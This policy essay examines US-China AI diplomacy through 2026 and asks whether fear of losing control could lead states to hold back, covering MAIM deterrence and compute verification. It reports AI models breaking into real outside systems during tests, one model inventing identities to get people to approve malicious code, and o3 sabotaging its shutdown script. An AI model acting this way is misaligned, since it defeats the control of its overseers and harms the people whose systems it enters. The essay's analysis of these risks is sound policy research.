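The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 came out of a British summit on the most advanced AI systems, in which Russia did not take part. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration is the only joint American and Chinese text in the table that clearly treats the behaviour of AI itself as a danger, but it is also among the least demanding. Governments promised to study the risks together and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances, without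 mentioning their armed forces.

### Geneva and Lima

Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI risks. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions, at the time mainly limits on the sale of advanced chips. Each side was therefore worried about what the other was doing on purpose, and a shared fear of accidents could do little to bring them together. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

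In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included that statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The presidents also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to rule anything out.

This was unusual for China, which has long avoided formal nuclear talks with Washington on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). But the promise is narrower than the one from 2022, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the information behind that decision. It was also easy to make, since a leader who lets a machine start a nuclear war gives up the most important power he has. Even the Soviet leaders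 who most wanted guaranteed retaliation never put a fully automatic system into service. Both sides therefore have little reason to break the promise, although neither can check that the other is keeping it.

### Loss of control in Chinese policy documents

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI more plainly than in their joint statements with Washington. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented in October 2023, China called on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its list of future risks included AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans". A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

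These frameworks guide the people who write technical standards. They do not prohibit companies from training particular systems. China's binding rules from the same period mostly covered content, labelling and algorithm registration.

The Chinese word for "controllable" is also ambiguous. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks from AI, asked for early warning and emergency response systems, and said AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. In the same speech he called for "independent and controllable" hardware and software, by which Chinese officials mean technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. A one-party state also has reasons to control what AI tells its citizens. So when Xi asks for human control, he may be worried about a runaway system, dependence on American chips, or political speech. The standards committee's list is better evidence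 of a fear of runaway systems, since AI copying itself and seeking power have nothing to do with foreign suppliers or censorship.

### The second Trump administration

American policy moved the other way in 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. In September, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

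Washington was more willing to talk to Beijing alone. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such models away from "non-state bad actors". The danger here is misuse by third parties, which is a convenient topic for two rivals because neither is under suspicion. Bessent also said it was of the utmost importance that the United States keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead.

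### September 2026: a dialogue and a channel

On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately respond (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

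Trump spent the same week rejecting the idea in public. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that super intelligence, his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic, but wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He claimed that this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a gap between this public posture and the administration's private diplomacy. The gap is real, but Trump could accept a channel for reporting accidents without changing his mind about guardrails, because such a channel does not limit what American companies may build.

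Hours after Trump's post, Xi stood next to him at the White House and said they should ensure that AI development "is always under human control". Roytburg points out that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before, and suggests that the phrase made Beijing look like the more responsible party. It may well have, but Xi hardly needed to borrow the phrase, since it had been in Chinese policy documents for three years.

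Late on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which US and Chinese officials would discuss the technology's possible benefits and risks, with another round due by November (The White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*). The two countries also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology. The Chinese text uses "AI", although the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

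The agreement commits the two countries to talk and to warn each other about incidents, but it doesn't define those incidents or limit what either country does with AI. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough or what each side would have to report. The channel is closer to the American–Soviet agreement of 1971 than to the Cold War hotline of 1963, to which some observers likened it, although the 1971 agreement named the events that each side had to report. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

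Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed a more ambitious sequence to the Security Council that week. Governments would first make small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have started with a version of the last step, which also requires them to give up the least.

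### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a third version, in which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

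These are three different promises. The first covers every military decision. The second covers only major actions, though it seems to apply for as long as they last. Under the third, a general could order an attack and then let a swarm of drones choose its own targets. "Involved" is weaker than "control", the word used in 2022 and 2024, since a person who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it is involved. But the promise covers much more than nuclear weapons, and because the administration uses "SI" for AI in general, it applies to ordinary military software as well as to systems that do not exist yet.

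China's account does not confirm any of this. In the official report for the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate better, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump proposes more cooperation in agriculture, energy and super intelligence. The report mentions no agreement on military AI. Beijing may have accepted the military pledge and left it out, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a firmer commitment. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment. Neither side has explained how the new pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

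It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as promised. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance it. He hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported him saying that the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. One week later the talks were still due. After Shenzhen, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without discussing a definition. The two governments may count that conversation as the November round. Neither Bessent's remarks on CNBC nor the Xinhua report mentions a separate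 meeting of officials.

### Russia

Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen too, and the three presidents signed a joint "Declaration toward Peace". They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists agreements on UN reform, more refined fuel, limits on international courts and nuclear war, but none on AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026).

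Russia does not appear to have matched the nuclear pledges of 2022 and 2024. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly invited both China and Russia to make such a pledge, and only China did. In UN discussions of autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have accepted that people should control such weapons but insisted that each state decide how.

Putin has argued more directly than Trump or Xi that fear will lead states to restrain AI. In February 2024 he told the American interviewer Tucker Carlson that nuclear powers had started to negotiate once they felt that their weapons threatened everyone's existence. He said that nobody could stop AI research now, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder, but that the time would come for an international agreement when countries saw AI's uncontrolled development as a threat. This is a prediction about what others will do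 later, and it does not commit Russia to anything now. It also suits Russia's interests, because Russia is well behind in AI and would gain if the leading countries slowed down.

### Which danger did they mean?

The leaders' stated reasons differ, and only some concern loss of control over AI itself. The nuclear pledges are mainly about escalation and who decides. The May 2026 protocol was about misuse. Xi spoke of human control at the White House in September, but the same day he told Trump that the two countries should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

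Bessent wanted the dialogue both to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an AI agent broke into a foreign network by itself, the intrusion could look exactly like an attack by the government of the country it came from. A warning through the channel might stop the other side from retaliating. This second reason involves both loss of control and escalation, and it is probably the easiest for both governments to accept, because a country benefits from such a warning even if it thinks talk of runaway superintelligence is nonsense.

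Cyberattacks came up mostly as an accusation, and fear of a rival's models is a reason to develop AI faster. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead.

Both governments had also dismissed the larger fear as a trick before they agreed to talk. Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both governments have since softened their language. China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026), but that wording does not suggest that it sees the talks as a way to restrain the technology.

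### The incidents of 2026

By the time Xi arrived in Washington, several AI companies had admitted that their systems had entered other people's computers without permission. The UN's scientific panel had described how OpenAI's agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems during tests. In June another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases between late July and early September in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they did. In a British government test, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to get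 them to approve malicious code. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their models.

All of these incidents were losses of control in the loose, recoverable sense, since people stopped the systems and the reported damage was small. Human mistakes contributed to some of them, as they do to most industrial accidents. But the incidents involved at least four companies, and nobody had ordered the break-ins.

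The timing suggests that the disclosures helped move governments to act. Bessent proposed the alert system within weeks of them, and officials who had just read about incidents would be expected to want a channel for handling them. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity.

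Something other than these incidents could have put AI on the agenda. American and Chinese officials were already discussing guardrails in May, before most of the incidents took place and before the public knew of any. The researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation themselves. In his reported remarks on the dialogue, Bessent speaks of serious incidents in general and names none. Trump's dismissals came after several of the disclosures, so the incidents had not persuaded him that the danger was serious enough to justify limits. The internal papers that might settle the matter will stay secret for years. For now, the incidents seem to have influenced the form of the September agreement more than they changed anyone's willingness to hold back.

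People drew opposite lessons from the same events. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese one. He concluded that the greater risk was control of AI by a few companies and countries. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman instead wanted more testing and faster reporting, which their companies could afford more easily than most.

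The Australian case shows a practical weakness in the new channel. OpenAI's agent entered the health portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. In the United States, private companies usually find out about such incidents first, and unless they have to report quickly to Washington, a warning could reach Beijing months too late. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet, since a report may reveal how capable a system is and whose network it entered.

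### What the same governments are building

On 30 November, eleven days after Shenzhen, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is to combine the armed forces' drone programmes and begin work by 1 October 2027, as DefenseScoop reported in December. The plan does not break the pledge that Bessent described, so the United States can apparently keep its promise to China and continue with what it was already planning. Commanders could launch large numbers of autonomous drones with a person involved in the launch order, which would satisfy at least the narrowest of his three versions. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve each attack.

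China and Russia are not visibly holding back either. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and it has since displayed a growing range of uncrewed weapons. Russia is testing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Even a pledge like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima would not clearly rule it out, because a person would presumably decide to launch it. The torpedo's behaviour during a long voyage, when its owners might be unable to reach it, would be a separate problem.

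The dialogue has not slowed the contest over chips either. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insisted that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition".

The officials in charge of the talks also do not control the weapons. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade set up the AI dialogue. The two armed forces have their own working group on preventing crises, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), a summary of a regular press briefing, the officers discussed how to carry out their leaders' agreements and avoid misjudgements. The spokesman did not mention AI. If the Shenzhen pledge is to change how either military operates, officers like these will have to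 decide what counts as a major action and what a person must do to be involved in one.

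## Could fear of losing control of AI lead great powers to hold back?

None of the pledges so far has made a great power give up an AI capability that it wanted. For fear of losing control to achieve that, five things would have to be true:

1. The country's leaders believe the danger is serious.
2. The danger falls on the state that builds the system, and not only on others.
3. Engineers cannot remove it cheaply.
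4. Holding back costs little, or the rival will hold back too.
5. Each side can check what the other is doing.

A government does not always need all five. Nixon gave up germ weapons without a good way to check on Moscow, because he thought he was losing little. But the more a state stands to lose by stopping, the more it needs to know about its rival. AI is a hard case because its danger and its value grow together. A system clever enough to escape its operators and resist recapture could also be very useful to a government that kept control of it.

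### Would leaders believe it?

Danzig's 2018 report for CNAS argued for worry in terms a defence ministry might accept. He wrote that superiority "is not synonymous with security", since it may deter attacks but not accidents. Rivals soon acquire what Americans invent and may handle it less carefully, so each advance also makes it more likely that someone else's accident will hurt Americans. Danzig therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control. He also thought nobody could reliably estimate that risk, which makes it hard for a president to weigh it against a particular programme's benefits.

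Much of the evidence that might persuade a president comes from companies that sell the technology. On 4 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years. It called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. According to Scientific American, sceptics read such warnings as business strategy, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained of a "hype train".

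Leaders who would rather not believe today's warnings about losing control of AI can easily dismiss Anthropic's because the company sells AI. Chinese leaders have a second excuse, since the company is American. Warning that its own product may become uncontrollable is an unlikely way for a company to attract investors, but Anthropic wanted a pause only if others joined it, so it risked little by calling for one. The science advisers who warned Nixon that germs might become established in animals, by contrast, had nothing to sell.

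Even a leader who believes the warnings may not hold back. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, accept some of the evidence that alarms supporters of restraint. They cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. It did so in 7 of 100 runs even when the researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. AI weapons, they write, are developing "a mind of their own". They nevertheless conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can and keep the technology from China. (By their own account, an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part of the essay that discusses this experiment.)

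### Who would be hurt?

A government may take the danger seriously but expect others to suffer from it. In the break-ins of 2026, for example, AI companies lost control of their systems, but the organisations whose computers the systems entered had to deal with much of the trouble.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be different, and they base their argument on their opponents' assumptions. People who want the United States to race usually say that the first state to build superintelligence could overwhelm any military, even a nuclear-armed one. If that is true, a system that escaped its builder's control could overwhelm the builder's military too. A decisive lead would also require progress too sudden for rivals to catch up, which would leave developers very little time to adapt their safeguards and make a loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman do not say how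 likely it would be.

They find two more dangers in the same assumptions. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to end up at America's mercy might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, which could threaten the democracy the project was meant to protect.

This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a sudden and decisive breakthrough. It is much less persuasive to a leader who thinks AI will spread gradually through the economy and the armed forces, as electricity did. That leader expects neither a decisive win nor a single moment of catastrophe, and will keep building. Katzke and Futerman do not object to this, since they distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead.

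A state has less reason to stop alone when a danger threatens everyone, because stopping protects it only from its own mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. Danzig thought the United States should therefore work with its opponents on agreed reporting systems, shared controls, joint emergency plans and treaties. Some of these measures, such as reporting accidents, would not restrain any state.

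### Would governments spend more on control instead?

Governments that fear losing control of a valuable weapon have usually tried first to make it safer for themselves, as Kennedy did with coded locks. Danzig similarly advised designing systems from the start to recover from failures, because he thought regaining control may be impossible once a military depends on a system. His example was the insecurity of digital networks, which nobody has managed to fix after the fact. He thought the most popular safeguard, keeping a person "in the loop", had a small and declining benefit.

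A state that spends on controlling a technology can act alone, needs no inspectors and keeps the technology. Such spending is also sensible where engineers can test a system, watch it fail and try again.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation in which trial and error would no longer be safe. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Each generation would design the next, so safeguards that had worked on one might fail on its successor, and nobody could rehearse the later stages without risking a disaster. Hendrycks and his coauthors think loss of control would be highly likely if people ran this process at full speed.

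There may be no easy way to keep control of AI that improves itself. But leaders cannot know in advance whether there is one, and every encouraging result from control research gives them a reason to carry on. Fear would probably lead states to spend more on control research long before it led them to stop development. How much more is hard to say, because competing states also have an incentive to move people and money from control research to making their systems more capable.

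Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere.

### What would a state give up?

A weapon's usefulness strongly affects whether states will agree to limit it. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, explain the desire for arms control as a balance between a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and a tendency to destabilise. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have mostly given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are much more useful. Lamberth and Scharre hardly discuss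 harm to the weapon's owner. The closest example is that of some rulers who banned early firearms because the weapons threatened their grip on power.

AI is very valuable by this measure. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson points to Ukraine, which makes and uses between 10,000 and 20,000 drones a day. He argues that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and that only AI could react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones. Weapons without crews can also be smaller, cheaper and disposable. Ferguson invests in AI companies, but a general with no financial interest in AI would probably agree with him about reaction times.

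Stopping AI development would also mean giving up civilian uses. Dodge and Hochberg note that the same model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins in one day, with no change that an inspector could count. Lamberth and Scharre also compare AI to electricity, but they are less pessimistic. States around 1900 could never have kept industrial technology out of war, yet they regulated some of its products, such as submarines and poison gas, with mixed success. States might now ban particular military uses of AI in the same way. Such bans would help more with weapons than with superintelligence, where the worry is about a general ability rather than a particular use.

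Moreover, private companies build most of these systems. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

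A foreign government may not care whether a company or the state is responsible for an AI system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. If Washington promised to hold back and an American company quietly carried on, Beijing might well conclude that the government had broken its word.

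### Would the rival follow?

China's position behind the United States has persuaded one writer that arms control is urgent and two others that it would be a trap.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues for a détente built on AI arms control. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its long-range weapons until it had caught up with the United States, but he thinks China needs to talk now because it is still behind. Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in early 2026, gave the United States a powerful means of cyberattack that China lacked. Ferguson fears that Beijing might respond by taking control of Taiwan's trade, and with it the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips. He thinks the United States needs a truce too, because its war with Iran has used up much of its stock of some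 weapons and it spends more on interest on its debt than on defence. He wants the two powers to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb.

Most of this is fear of what a rival, a criminal or a terrorist might do with AI. Ferguson closes by warning that an "alien intelligence" created by humans could wipe out humanity, but his bargain would work just as well if every system obeyed its owner perfectly. The time for such a bargain was also short, since Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

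Dodge and Hochberg think China would welcome an agreement because it is behind, and slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They also think China would cheat. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet cheating during the Cold War. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after Moscow had signed the treaty banning such weapons, is a strong example.

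But Dodge and Hochberg assume that cheating only benefits the cheater, as it usually does when a treaty limits missiles. If Chinese leaders believed that an advanced system might escape, they would expect secretly building one to endanger China first. Fear of losing control could therefore make an agreement partly self-enforcing, which fear of a rival's weapons cannot do. This works only if both governments hold the belief strongly enough. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated would cheat, as Dodge and Hochberg expect.

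The risk a state takes by holding back also depends on how the winner would behave. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a promise by the United States, if it leads in AI, not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. If rivals believed the promise, they would have less reason to attack or to develop AI recklessly. But it is hard to believe, because a government that keeps its word today might not once it is much stronger, and the next president might want different things. Patell and Guest think the promise could still help, because a rival that doubts whether total dominance is possible does not need complete reassurance.

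### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a voluntary halt to fail without a threat of force. Militaries want AI with hacking and other abilities that a moratorium would treat as danger signs, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose a kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that tried to build superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the system's training. If that failed, they might openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them.

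This threat is credible because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from a commercial chatbot.

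A state that held back under this threat would do so because it feared sabotage by its rival, even if it had complete confidence in its own engineers. If it were afraid of its own superintelligence, it would not need threats to make it stop. The rival, in turn, would fear that the state's system might escape or that it might work as intended. Fear of losing control therefore plays a part in MAIM, but each state fears that the other will lose control.

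MAIM could also make accidents worse. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for a saboteur. But the same ambiguity would make it harder for a government to tell whether it had lost control of a system or been attacked, so it might retaliate for its own mistake. A saboteur who corrupts data to weaken a system might instead make it less predictable. States would also still need to check on each other's projects, since a state cannot threaten a project it does not know about.

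### Checking computing power

Nearly all proposals for verifying a limit on advanced AI start with chips. A large training run needs thousands of them for months, and few companies can make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a state used its declared computing as it says it did, and that it has no large amount of undeclared computing.

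They describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that estimate how much computing a site has done
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

Several of these methods work together. For example, inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run on a small group of chips that both sides trust. If the results matched, the declaration would probably be true, and power meters could then show whether the site had also done undeclared work. Spying, interviews and whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical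 methods until researchers substantially improve them. They also warn that even a perfectly verifiable rule might not make AI safe.

Hidden computing is the harder part of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers tracking chips more promising than searching for secret data centres. Several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, and a ban on such runs would give cheats a good reason to split them across sites. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous monitoring of declared sites. It suggests slowing the connections between chips so they could still run existing models but not train large new ones.

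That might not be enough to stop AI from improving itself. The 10,000 artificial researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would be copies of an existing model, and running them could look much like serving customers. Inspectors might catch the training runs eventually needed to test their designs, but by then much of the research would be done. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore proposes restrictions on research as well as limits on computing. The research restrictions would be even harder to check, because developing a good idea can take very little electricity.

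Any fixed limit on computing would also weaken with time. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing needed to reach a given standard in one test of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a job that needed 16,000 chips would need 1,000 three years later. Other kinds of AI may progress faster or slower, but inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more ordinary businesses to it.

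Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and verification has tended to succeed when such distinctions are easy to make. Their claim looks doubtful while companies develop their most powerful systems as commercial products. Olson and Schechner report that Anthropic, which favours verification, has conceded that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Charles Ferguson raises the familiar objection that inspections invite spying.

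Dodge and Hochberg say meaningful verification is almost impossible against an adversary. But they also want the United States and its allies to keep advanced chips away from China, including chips that smugglers have already delivered and chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. That would require much of the same tracking as verification, so if Washington can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it can probably also detect some kinds of cheating. It would still miss chips that China made itself, and China would want to check American chips in return.

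### Which limits are most likely?

The table ranks four possible limits from most to least likely. The gap between the last two is small.

| Limit | Why the builder might fear the system | What it gives up by holding back | Can the rival check? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on any nuclear launch | A mistaken launch would bring retaliation | Almost nothing | Hardly, but it need not | Good |
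| People approve major attacks | Weapons could start or widen a war by mistake | Little if people approve only the start, a lot if they approve every strike | Partly, by watching how weapons behave | Fair for a weak rule |
| No AI that improves itself without people | Safeguards may not hold from one generation to the next | Possibly a decisive lead | Partly, with tools that still need work | Poor for now |
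| No superintelligence | It could overwhelm its own builder | The largest prize, and perhaps much ordinary progress | Partly, but over many sites and years | Poorest |

A limit on AI's role in nuclear launch has good prospects because leaders would want it even without a rival. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, writes that when most people hear of AI and nuclear weapons, they first think of a machine starting a nuclear war, so nobody has to explain the danger to a president. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe how much AI a country used in its nuclear command system. That would ruin most agreements, but neither side gains much by cheating on this one.

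Autonomous attacks are harder to restrict because speed has military value. An army loses little by having a person approve an offensive days in advance, but a person cannot approve each shot against a swarm of incoming drones. Because AI software cannot be seen from outside a weapon, Lamberth and Scharre suggested banning all small armed drones, whether or not they used AI. They also observed that a weapon is easier to ban before armies rely on it. It is too late to do that for small drones, because armies already rely on them in the war in Ukraine.

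Lamberth and Scharre warn that rules are fragile if states can break them by accident. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler began the Blitz, and both sides abandoned the restraint they had shown over bombing cities. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could end an agreement in the same way. They therefore suggest starting with behaviour that outsiders can see, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels and how armed ones signal before they use force.

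AI that improves itself comes next because the reason to fear it is more specific than the reason to fear superintelligence. A government could keep developing and selling AI while requiring that people direct the research. But nobody has a clear test for when people have stopped directing it, and a state that ignored the rule might gain a lead that no other state could close.

States are least likely to hold back from superintelligence as a whole, because it offers the largest potential gains and nobody knows at what point the danger begins. Charles Ferguson doubts that the United States or China would accept any limit on it while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several companies have similar ambitions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do. If self-improvement is the quickest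 way to superintelligence, limiting that alone might provide much of the safety of a broader limit while requiring states to give up less.

### What if there were a disaster?

Supporters of restraint often expect a shock to change minds. Baker and colleagues mention the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both led fairly quickly to international cooperation, and after the missile crisis it was between bitter rivals. An AI disaster might do the same, but only if it made governments afraid of losing control of AI themselves. If terrorists used AI to make a weapon, governments would have a reason to keep AI from terrorists, but no reason to give it up themselves. If a system escaped from a Chinese company and did most of its damage abroad, the Chinese government might be more embarrassed than frightened.

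A smaller accident that engineers could explain would probably lead to better testing, more money for controlling AI and perhaps rules on reporting. The Soviet authorities moved their anthrax production after the deaths at Sverdlovsk, and the Americans changed their procedures after the false alarms of missile attack in 1979 and 1980, but neither gave up the capability that had frightened them.

The type of accident could still change the order of the table. If a swarm of drones attacked the wrong country, the case for requiring human approval of major attacks would be stronger, but armies would still want drones. An AI research system that copied itself out of a laboratory and resisted attempts to shut it down would be more disturbing, because it would confirm the specific warning about self-improvement. A limit on self-improvement could then overtake limits on autonomous weapons, if both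 governments agreed on what had happened. They might not, because when states openly threaten to sabotage each other's projects, the country that suffered the accident could easily blame its rival.

Even two governments that feared losing control of AI would need a way to check on each other. *The Closing Window* recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places, and having the United States and China tell each other where their large data centres are. These measures would not stop AI development, but they would keep a halt possible in case governments ever want one. Without them, both governments could want to stop after a disaster but be unable to trust each other. Governments could begin interviewing staff within weeks, but they could not design, test and install monitoring equipment in thousands of buildings that quickly.

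## How does this case for restraint compare with the humanitarian one?

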